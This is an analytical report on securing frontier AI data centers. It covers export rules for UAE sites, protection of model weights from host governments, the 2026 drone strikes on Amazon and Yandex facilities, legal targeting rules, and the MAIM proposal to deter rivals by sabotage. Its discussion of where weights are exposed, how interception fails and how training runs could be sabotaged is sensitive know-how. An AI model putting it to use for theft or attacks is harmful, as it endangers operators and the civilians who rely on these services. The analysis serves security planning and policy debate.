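The rule mainly controls who receives the hardware, which is the easiest thing to check. If 35,000 accelerators arrive in racks of 72, they fill about 486 racks, which an inspector spending a minute on each could count in about eight hours. Counting them doesn't show who is using them, however. A Chinese company could rent computing power through an intermediary without moving any chips, and US export rules have generally not treated remote rental as an export. Just Security therefore objected to the loss of the earlier limits on Chinese access. It also warned that the US government now has less visibility and less legal authority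 for protecting model weights in the UAE.

The Commerce Department has kept some control through an export control officer in the UAE and an approval of G42 and Core42 that expires on April 6, 2027, unless the department decides otherwise. The two are supposed to become American companies by then or apply again. Becoming American would give US regulators more power over G42, but the buildings would still be under Emirati law.

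The rule may change. It also promises favorable treatment for export applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) notes that MGX had made a $2 billion investment using a digital currency issued by a company linked to the Trump family, and that Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted the commerce secretary to testify about the decision. A developer planning to use a building for 20 years should assume that a later administration could restore the license conditions.

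### Saudi Arabia's slower route

Saudi Arabia has similar ambitions but didn't get the same treatment in July. Its state-backed company Humain plans more than 6 gigawatts of capacity and had talked of 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years. Humain received at least some Blackwell chips in December 2025. Fattah and colleagues reported that it was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors, and that Amazon planned to make up to 50 megawatts available in the kingdom by 2028.

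Because the Saudi projects need licenses, Washington has more say over them, including over Chinese suppliers. Lawfare noted that Huawei was helping the Saudi government build a data platform and that an investment arm of the state oil company had backed the Chinese AI developer Zhipu. Saudi officials have also begun to emphasize using AI over training new models, which would make their data centers less attractive to someone trying to steal weights, regardless of what the chips can do.

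### What changes across a border

A host government can use its legal powers instead of breaking in. *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), from the US think tank Brookings, points out that local law may let the government compel a company to disclose data or change how it operates. Even close allies have such powers, and an American operator also has to obey court orders at home. Abroad, however, a company may face an order that conflicts with US law or US interests, and its employees on site risk arrest if it refuses.

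The best protection against a government order for the model weights is to make sure nobody in the country can comply. If a key service in the United States holds the decryption keys and releases them only to attested servers, a local manager can't hand over readable weights from storage. The host government can still order the manager to shut the site down or admit inspectors to the server floor.

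A host's intelligence service also has many legitimate reasons to be near the equipment. Customs officers can open shipments, and the state licenses telephone and internet companies. At Stargate UAE, a company controlled by the national security adviser is responsible for construction. The American embassy in Moscow became unusable because its walls, made in Soviet factories, contained listening devices. The UAE is a US partner, and nobody has reported hidden devices at the Abu Dhabi site, but an operator that didn't supervise construction would have trouble ruling them out.

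Staff are harder to vet as well. According to one estimate cited by Just Security, only about 15% of the UAE's AI workers were educated there. An employer may need records from several countries to check one technician, and some of those countries won't cooperate. The UAE government also decides who may live and work in the country, so it can pressure even an employee who has done nothing wrong. An operator can bring in American staff to work on the racks, but they would need visas from the same government.

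The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American chips, Reuters reported. Two facts from Lawfare are reasons to check how thoroughly it has done so. G42 gave up its investments in Chinese companies such as ByteDance in 2024, but they passed to another investment vehicle controlled by the same national security adviser. Abu Dhabi's government services platform also ran on Tencent's cloud. These ties mean that the UAE had something to lose in a dispute with China, which could affect how it responds to a Chinese request, but they don't show that China can reach OpenAI's systems.

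Seizure would be unusual here because G42 already owns the buildings and probably the chips. If relations broke down, OpenAI could stop releasing decryption keys, leaving G42 with working accelerators and encrypted files. Weights in the memory of running servers would still be exposed, so the operator needs a way to erase them that doesn't depend on local staff. G42 has a strong reason not to attempt a seizure, because it would lose access to American spare parts, firmware updates and newer chips.

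Leverage is a more likely problem than seizure because the host can use it without doing anything drastic. A developer with 1 of its 10 gigawatts in one foreign country could lose that site and carry on. If it had 5 there, it would need years to replace them, and a hint about new taxes or delayed visas might be enough to change its decisions. Brookings adds that the United States might end up with new commitments to defend such a country, and cautiously compares this to US dependence on chip factories in Taiwan.

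Investment adds to the host's influence. Gulf funds are major backers of OpenAI and Anthropic, and in November regional funds were reportedly discussing a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion, Lee wrote. A company may be slower to close a risky site if the site's owner also funds the company, though buying shares doesn't give an investor access to weights.

### The argument over building in the Gulf

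Supporters' first argument is that power is easier to get in the UAE than in the United States. Connecting a large data center to the American grid can take years in some areas, and several states are considering moratoriums on new ones. The Abu Dhabi campus was to draw on nuclear, solar and gas power. But that supply has limits too. According to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026), the full campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand.

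The second attraction is capital. G42 is paying for the buildings, and the UAE also agreed to invest in Stargate data centers in the United States. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* presents the two investments as a package. It also says the cluster could serve people within 2,000 miles, up to half the world's population.

The Trump administration defended the deals mainly as a way to compete with China. If Gulf governments build on Nvidia chips and American clouds, Chinese suppliers have less opportunity to sell to them. The Center on Global Energy Policy described this as a bet that sales and innovation would outweigh the greater risk of technology reaching adversaries. Lawfare supported using the deals to compete with China, but only if Washington attached conditions, such as replacing Chinese cloud services and limiting investment in Chinese AI. Without conditions, it warned, the United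 States would give up its leverage for little in return.

Opponents think that has now happened. Just Security argued in August that the UAE had received nearly everything it wanted without making new security commitments. It also doubted that the Gulf could still build faster than the United States. Before the war, a 100-megawatt data center took about 22 months to connect in the UAE and two years in the United States. A six-month wartime delay would raise the UAE's time to about 28 months, four months longer than in the United States.

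The same analysis found that returns in the UAE would probably fall below those in the United States if such a delay were combined with a 10% rise in construction costs, excluding computing equipment, and war insurance at 0.5% of capital spending a year. If the full cluster costs $37.9 billion, as Epoch AI estimates, that insurance would cost about $190 million a year. A firm that sells blast-proof panels told Fattah and colleagues that hardening a data center with walls and protection for servers would add 5% to 7% to its cost, not counting missile interceptors.

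Gulf investors seem less worried than foreign ones. G42's data center developer, Khazna, said it had seen no drop in demand. Winston Ma, an investor who teaches at New York University, warned that without long-term commitments from Western cloud companies, the projects could become "high-tech real estate with empty servers."

The war has badly weakened the argument about speed, but the arguments about capital and partnership are still good. Neither requires a developer to put its most valuable model in Abu Dhabi. An Emirati ministry that uses an ordinary American model on an American cloud is just as much a customer.

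### Choosing a site

A company choosing a location has to weigh more than electricity prices. The table compares Abu Dhabi with a hypothetical site in the remote interior of the United States.

| Factor | Abu Dhabi | Remote US interior |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Gas, nuclear and solar, but the full campus would need a large share | Grid connection may take years; on-site generation is faster |
| Law | Emirati authorities can compel access or closure | Federal and state authorities can, subject to US courts |
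| Alliance | Close US defense partner with its own ties to China | No foreign host |
| Hostile weapons | Within easy range of Iranian drones and missiles | Long-range missiles, or small drones launched nearby |
| Natural hazards | Extreme heat, dust and occasional flash floods | Depends on the site: tornadoes, wildfires, ice storms |
| Overlooking land | Mostly flat, but neighbors depend on the plot | Developer can often buy the surrounding land |
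| Fiber routes | Depends heavily on undersea cables | Few routes, so one careless digger may cut service |
| Distance to responders | Near a city and a military base | Police may be an hour away |

A company is better off first ruling out any site with a danger it can't accept or reduce, and then comparing the remaining sites by the cost of fixing their problems. If it added up scores for each factor instead, cheap electricity could make up for being in missile range.

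Money can fix several of the American site's weaknesses. A second fiber line on a different route would keep the site connected if a digger cut the first. A developer could also buy a one-kilometer strip around a 315-acre site to keep strangers with cameras and antennas at a distance. That would add about 1,900 acres, which would cost less than $10 million at $5,000 an acre. The strip wouldn't stop a drone, but it would give guards more time to detect a person or vehicle.

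Slow police response is also fixable, because on-site guards can be at the door within five minutes. Keeping ten guards on duty around the clock takes at least 42 people working 40 hours a week, and closer to 50 with holidays and sickness. That is a small expense for a campus that costs billions.

The developer can't fix the Abu Dhabi campus's most serious problem, its exposure to air attack, because governments control air defense. The air base that might help protect the campus is itself a target. The developer can't protect the undersea cables either. Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* reports that in October Iran's security chief named data centers and undersea cables as targets if fighting resumed. It forecasts that the Middle East will remain risky for data centers even after the war ends.

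### Three workloads in two places

The same building can be a bad place for one job and a sensible place for another.

| Workload | Abu Dhabi | Remote US interior |
|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model | No. It exposes weights, code and ideas, and being near customers doesn't help | Yes, with strong security and enough power |
| Serving a frontier model's weights | Not if a state would badly want the model; otherwise only with keys held abroad and strict controls | Yes, though distant customers wait slightly longer |
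| Serving a weaker model | Yes, with backup capacity elsewhere | Possible, but it uses up a site suited to more sensitive work |

The only advantages of training in Abu Dhabi are electricity and funding. A training run needs checkpoints, current research code and engineers with extensive access, so the host country's spies would have more to steal and more people to approach. An attack could also interrupt the run for months. Saving checkpoints abroad would preserve the progress, but the developer would still need another cluster large enough to continue the run.

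Serving a frontier model from the UAE saves a user in Abu Dhabi about 0.12 seconds per exchange compared with a server in the United States, which is noticeable in a spoken conversation but hardly matters for a long written answer. It also means the developer puts complete copies of the model on machines that the host can physically reach. Encryption and attestation make theft harder, but today's accelerators aren't built to resist someone with a laboratory and plenty of time.

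A thief gains little from stealing a weaker model, especially if similar models are free to download. If a missile hits the building, the developer can send requests to another region, which will return the same answers more slowly. Customers' data are still at risk. A local hospital's records are already subject to Emirati law, but a foreign company may not want its requests processed in the UAE and should be able to choose another region.

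Brookings therefore asks which assets and workloads can go in which countries, and under what conditions. Data centers already serve customers worldwide, and a ban on building abroad would give up the commercial benefits of serving weaker models to prevent a danger that comes mainly from the strongest. General permission would accept that danger to keep the benefits. Brookings also groups research inference with training, which is sensible because researchers often run models that their company hasn't released, so an inference job isn't necessarily safe to send overseas.

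The paper only sets out the questions, and Brookings plans to publish its framework over the following nine months. Google's charitable arm is funding the work, and Google has data centers in the Gulf, so readers have reason to check whether the eventual conditions are strict enough to inconvenience a cloud company.

Any such framework has to deal with changes in use. A frontier model may be ordinary in a year and could then move to Abu Dhabi with little risk. But accelerators that serve a weak model can serve a much stronger one after only a file transfer. The July rule doesn't require an approved operator to tell the US government when that happens.

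## The 2026 drone strikes on data centers

The 2026 drone strikes showed that Abu Dhabi's exposure to air attack is a real weakness. On March 1, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the UAE, and another landed close enough to damage one in Bahrain. In October, after Russia had attacked data centers in Ukraine, Ukraine struck three sites belonging to Yandex, often called Russia's Google. No leading AI developer has reported losing a model in these attacks, but the attacks put large data centers out of action for months and destroyed data that customers had stored nowhere else.

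### Fire, power and water in the Gulf

Iran was retaliating for a joint US-Israeli military campaign. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reported that Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military.

Amazon said the strikes damaged the structures and the power supply, and that water used on the fires caused further damage. A large data hall can survive a small explosion at one end, but the fire can affect equipment throughout the hall. Firefighters usually want the electricity off before they spray water, and shutting it off also stops the cooling. Water and soot also reach racks that the blast didn't. Amazon hasn't said how much equipment it lost to each kind of damage.

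Amazon warned from the start that recovery would be "prolonged," according to Bloomberg Law's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). On September 15, more than six months later, it gave up on some of the data. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, set out what Amazon had lost:

- **UAE:** everything stored only in one of the region's three availability zones. Work on the other two continued.
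- **Bahrain:** everything stored only in that region. Amazon promised its next update for early 2027.

Most customers had already moved their work elsewhere, using backups or data they could still reach.

### Why three zones weren't enough

An availability zone is one or more data centers that should keep working if a neighboring zone fails. Chan (2026) explained in *Iran’s revenge* that each Amazon region has at least three zones, all within 100 kilometers of one another. Amazon keeps them this close so that a bank, for example, can record each payment in two zones at once without a noticeable delay, since light crosses 100 kilometers of fiber in about half a millisecond.

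This works well against a fire, a flood or a failed substation, because such accidents rarely happen in two zones at the same time. Suppose each of three zones has a 1% chance of a long outage in a given year, independent of the others. The chance that at least two fail in the same year is:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

That is about once in 3,400 years. Adding a 5% annual chance of a war in which the enemy deliberately attacks two zones raises the total risk to about 5%, roughly 170 times higher, with no change in the operator's engineering. Another 100 kilometers between zones adds little protection against a drone that has already crossed the Gulf.

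*War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) reports that the strikes disabled two of the three UAE zones and impaired one in Bahrain. If each UAE zone normally runs at 60% of capacity, losing one raises the load on the other two to 90%, and losing two raises the load on the last to 180%. Companies that had outages included three large Emirati banks and the ride-hailing service Careem.

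A second Bahrain zone failed in April and took the whole region offline. Tangermann (2026), in *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data*, attributed the failure to another drone attack and quoted Amazon's admission that the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand."

Customers were responsible for keeping copies in a distant region, but some weren't allowed to because data residency laws require many banks, hospitals and government agencies to store their data inside the country. Christian expects that governments may have to permit foreign backups. Ukraine changed its rules shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 to allow government data to move to clouds abroad. Keeping an encrypted copy overseas and the keys at home would be a sensible compromise, as long as one strike can't destroy every copy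 of the keys.

### Russia's attacks and Ukraine's response

Starting in late September, Russian forces damaged or destroyed the data centers of at least eight Ukrainian companies, according to the independent Russian news outlet Meduza (*Ukraine hit a data center operated by the Russian tech giant Yandex*). Russia's Defense Ministry called the campaign a "forced digital detox," which leaves little doubt that the attacks were intentional.

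Ukraine then hit four sites in a week:

- **October 8, Sasovo.** Drones started a fire at a Yandex data center inside a machine-tool plant, and the data center shut down. Yandex confirmed the attack, and NASA's fire maps showed a blaze there shortly after 2 a.m., as The Insider's *Ukrainian drones hit Yandex site in first major attack* (2026) reported. The Russian news agency Interfax ran Yandex's statement with the drones replaced by "an incident."
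- **October 9, Kaluga.** Yandex said the strike knocked out several modules. It had earlier called this site its most powerful in Russia, according to The Insider's *Drones attack two Yandex data centers in two days* (2026).
- **October 11, Vladimir.** The data center shut down completely. Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*, quoted Yandex as saying that its cloud platform was now in "emergency mode."
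- **October 14, Balakovo.** Drones attacked a data center that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was still building. A senior Sberbank executive confirmed the attack in The Moscow Times' *Ukrainian Drones Hit Sberbank Data Center After Yandex Attacks* (2026). The regional governor said the raid on the city killed one person and damaged homes, according to The Insider's *Ukrainian drones attack Russia’s largest Sberbank data center* (2026).

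Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) adds a server farm belonging to the social network VKontakte.

Yandex regularly rehearsed shutting down one of its six data centers and moving the work to the other five, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis*. But in the strikes it lost two completely and part of another. If all six were the same size and ran at 80% of capacity, losing one would leave the other five at 96%, but losing two would require the other four to run at 120%. On the day of the third strike, Yandex changed its user agreement to disclaim liability for drone and missile attacks.

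The outages left people in Russia unable to pay for things, call taxis or read their email. According to Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026), they also affected an airport in St. Petersburg and glucose monitoring services for people with diabetes, and stopped taxi and food orders in three Central Asian countries.

In November, Yandex said it couldn't recover 2.84% of its cloud customers' data. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) estimated the loss at roughly 100,000 terabytes. Customers who had used Yandex's backup tools lost nothing. *Strikes on 20-petaflop supercomputers ignite foreign cloud migration* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company has since changed its default backup settings. This change may save more data in the next attack than physical barriers would, because customers often keep the default settings.

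The evidence for these events varies in quality:

| Target | What the owner or other evidence confirms | What rests on one side's word |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, UAE and Bahrain | Physical damage, long outages, permanent data loss | Iran's claim that Amazon's support for the US military justified the attack |
| Ukrainian data centers | Russia acknowledged the campaign | The military value of the targets |
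| Yandex | Two sites shut, one damaged, 2.84% of data lost | Yandex's claim that its supercomputers survived; President Zelensky's claim that the strikes reduced bot activity on social media |
| Sberbank | Drones attacked the site, and photographs suggest damage | How much the attack delayed the project |

### What happened to the AI chips

Sasovo housed two of the three supercomputers that Yandex uses to train its language models. They run on Nvidia A100 accelerators, which came out in 2020. The Council on Foreign Relations expected the strikes to set back Russian AI because Russia can't easily replace American-designed chips. But the Council published its analysis before Yandex said, on October 26, that all three machines were undamaged and that it had moved them to new sites.

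Udinmwen's headline nevertheless described the supercomputers as damaged. Yandex had an interest in reassuring investors, and no outsider has published an inspection. But Yandex's claim is probably true of at least most of the hardware, because it was specific, and customers and staff could expose it as false if the machines never came back into service.

Yandex could move its three supercomputers partly because they are independent systems, according to a source cited in Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026). A cluster of 100,000 accelerators that trains one model on a shared network would be much harder to move, and few other buildings would have enough power for it.

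The sites hit in October had about 11% of Russia's data center capacity, and full repairs could take up to six months, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). The Balakovo attack mainly affects future capacity because the site is unfinished. KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions* describes it as Russia's biggest data center. Amazon's updates on the Gulf don't mention accelerators, so the effect on AI hardware there is unknown.

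### What protection costs

The Council on Foreign Relations said data centers are vulnerable because they are large, they can't move, and their systems depend on one another. A typical one covers about 100,000 square feet, and AI campuses are far bigger. Satellite images show where they are. Even undamaged accelerators are useless without the transformers and cooling equipment outside the building.

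The table compares the main protections. Its prices are rough public estimates.

| Measure | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Blast walls and panels | 5% to 7% of construction cost, according to a company that sells panels | Outdoor equipment and direct hits |
| Underground halls | No reliable figure for an AI campus | Power and cooling still come from the surface |
| Interceptors | A few thousand dollars for a small interceptor drone, about $4 million for a Patriot missile | Large raids can overwhelm them |
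| Spare transformers and pumps | One matching spare can cover several units | Replaces equipment, not a building |
| Dispersal over more sites | Extra land, staff, guards and network links | More places to steal from |
| Distant backup | About $40 a month to store 2 terabytes in an ordinary cloud | Saves the data but doesn't restore the service |

Hardening is good value against fragments and near misses, such as the drone that landed near Amazon's site in Bahrain. Fire walls between halls and drains for firefighting water would also help, because much of the damage comes after the explosion. Protecting a $2 billion data center would cost $100 million to $140 million, or 5% to 7% of that amount.

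Small data centers can operate underground, and several European facilities already occupy former Cold War shelters, as Meduza noted in October. But nearly all the electricity that enters an AI data center turns into heat. Removing 200 megawatts of heat takes almost five tonnes of water a second if the water warms by 10°C. The pipes, pumps and coolers needed for this have to reach the surface somewhere. If the UAE builds its underground halls, they will probably protect the accelerators better than the service, which a strike on the surface cooling equipment could still interrupt.

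**Active defense** has to work almost every time. If each interceptor has a 90% chance of stopping its target, the chance of stopping all 20 drones in a raid is only 12%. A 90% chance of stopping all 20 would require a success rate of 99.5% per drone. A typical long-range attack drone costs perhaps $20,000 to $50,000, so using Patriot missiles against large numbers of them is prohibitively expensive. Cheap interceptor drones are more practical, but companies generally can't operate these defenses themselves. In the United States, a private company usually may not even jam a drone over its own land.

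**Dispersal** suits services that can run in many places. After Ukrainian attacks on its large warehouses, the Russian retailer Wildberries decided to spread its goods over smaller ones, and Meduza suggested that Yandex might do the same. Dispersal is poorly suited to training a frontier model because training needs very fast links between accelerators.

### How many copies to keep

Storing a distant copy of a model costs almost nothing compared with training it, but each copy adds to the risk of theft. Suppose each site has a 5% chance per year of losing its copy in a disaster or attack, and a 1% chance of letting someone steal it:

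| Sites with a copy | Chance of losing every copy | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 2% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 3% |
| 5 | Almost zero | 5% |

Keeping a second copy of the model cuts the risk of losing it 20-fold. Going from three copies to five barely affects that risk but adds two percentage points to the risk of theft. Two or three copies are therefore enough for most developers. This assumes that the sites fail independently, so two copies within range of the same enemy may protect against loss little better than one.

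A backup only has to store the weights, so the developer can encrypt them, keep the drives offline in a guarded vault, and keep the keys elsewhere. A thief would then need to break into two places. The developer should test the backup regularly, including the keys, because it can't recover the model from the backup without them.

### When a data center is a lawful target

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. Russia, Ukraine, the UAE and Bahrain have joined it. Iran, Israel and the United States haven't, but most states accept its basic definition of a military target as binding on everyone.

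Under that definition, an attacker may strike a building only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an "effective contribution to military action" and destroying it offers a "definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. A data center that processes drone footage for an army would normally qualify, but one that serves only banks and hospitals wouldn't.

Many data centers do both military and civilian work, and the military use can make the whole building a lawful target. The attacker still has to take feasible precautions and call off the strike if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Suppose an army uses 2% of a data center's servers to plan air raids, and the rest process payments and store hospital records. If the attacker could disable the military servers with a cyberattack, or cut only the army's connection, bombing the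 building would be hard to justify.

Deaths and wrecked buildings clearly count as harm, but lawyers disagree about whether the loss of civilian data counts as damage to a civilian object, and about how to weigh a week without electronic payments. There is a stronger case for counting the failure of a glucose monitor, because it can injure someone.

Applied to the 2026 strikes, these rules leave a lot open:

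- **Iran's reason is too general.** A company that works for the US military somewhere doesn't make all its buildings military targets. Iran would need evidence about what these particular data centers did, and it hasn't published any.
- **Ukraine called its strikes a response to Russia's.** The treaty prohibits reprisals against civilian objects, so retaliation isn't enough. Ukraine would have to show that the Yandex sites contributed to Russia's war. They may have, but training a commercial language model or hosting social media bots wouldn't obviously qualify.
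- **Russia's "digital detox" has the same problem.** Cutting civilians off from the internet isn't a military advantage.
- **An unfinished building can qualify.** "Purpose" covers intended future use, so the Balakovo site could be a lawful target if Russia planned to use it for the military. A wish to slow Russian AI in general would be a weaker argument.

The US government takes a broader view than most, holding that an enemy's "war-sustaining" economic activity can be a lawful target. That could cover a data center whose profits fund a war. An enemy could apply the same argument to American AI companies.

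The treaty also requires governments to keep military targets away from civilians where feasible. An AI company can help by running military work in separate buildings. This would protect its other customers, though an enemy may not know or care which buildings are used for military work.

### Sabotage in peacetime

Publicly documented attacks outside war have been much smaller. In 2021, the FBI arrested Seth Pendley, a Texan who planned to blow up an Amazon data center in Virginia, after he tried to buy explosives from an undercover agent. He was sentenced to ten years in prison. On Christmas Day 2020, a man blew up his motorhome beside an AT&T telephone exchange in Nashville, disrupting emergency calls in several states. The FBI concluded that he wanted to kill himself, so the exchange may not have been his target. In September 2025, arsonists burned two electricity pylons in Berlin and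 cut off power to about 50,000 customers. An anonymous letter said they were targeting technology companies in a nearby science park.

None of these cases involved a frontier AI cluster, and nobody has publicly shown that a state has sabotaged one in peacetime. Gladstone AI's account of a failed attack is too vague to count as proof.

### Could the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

Some strategists think states should plan openly for such attacks. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

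Their argument starts from the fear that one country will build AI far more capable than anyone else's. Its rivals would be in danger whether it used that AI to dominate them or lost control of it, so they would have good reason to sabotage the project before it succeeded. They could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs, then attack data centers physically if those failed. If every government expects this, none has much to gain from racing ahead.

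Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued that this situation already exists and that governments should make it more stable. They recommended making the steps of escalation clear in advance, building data centers far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and letting rivals verify more of what goes on inside.

MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence, except that a state has to act before its rival finishes instead of threatening to retaliate after an attack. It therefore has to know how close the rival is, and critics doubt that it could. Satellites can count buildings and cooling units, but they can't detect a new algorithm that makes the same chips ten times more useful. A state that overestimates its rival's progress might start a war over an ordinary commercial model, while one that underestimates it would act too late.

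A strike may also achieve too little. Ukraine disabled two Yandex data centers, but Yandex says it moved all its supercomputers within 18 days of the first attack. A developer with a checkpoint stored elsewhere could resume training once it found enough accelerators. Replacing those in the largest clusters might take many months, so sabotage could still delay a determined rival, but a state would have to keep attacking to stop it.

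The most serious objection to threatening strikes on data centers is the risk of escalation. Iran and Ukraine were already at war when they launched their strikes. Bombing a data center in Wisconsin or Inner Mongolia would be an attack on a nuclear power, and its government couldn't be sure what was coming next. A threat that dangerous to carry out may not be believable. A threat of covert sabotage is more believable, but if the victim blames a software bug, it has no reason to change its behavior.

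Defenders of MAIM can reply that deterrence doesn't need certainty. Even a modest chance of losing a cluster worth tens of billions of dollars might make a government more willing to negotiate. The 2026 strikes make the physical threat easier to believe, but they are poor evidence that it restrains anyone. Russia attacked Ukraine's data centers even though Ukraine could strike Russian ones, and Ukraine then attacked Russia's.

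MAIM also conflicts with the rest of data center security because it depends on data centers staying vulnerable to the same spies and saboteurs that operators are trying to keep out. If a country hid its clusters underground, guarded them to Security Level 5 and kept spare copies abroad, its rivals might think it was preparing to win the race, and they might attack before the work was finished.
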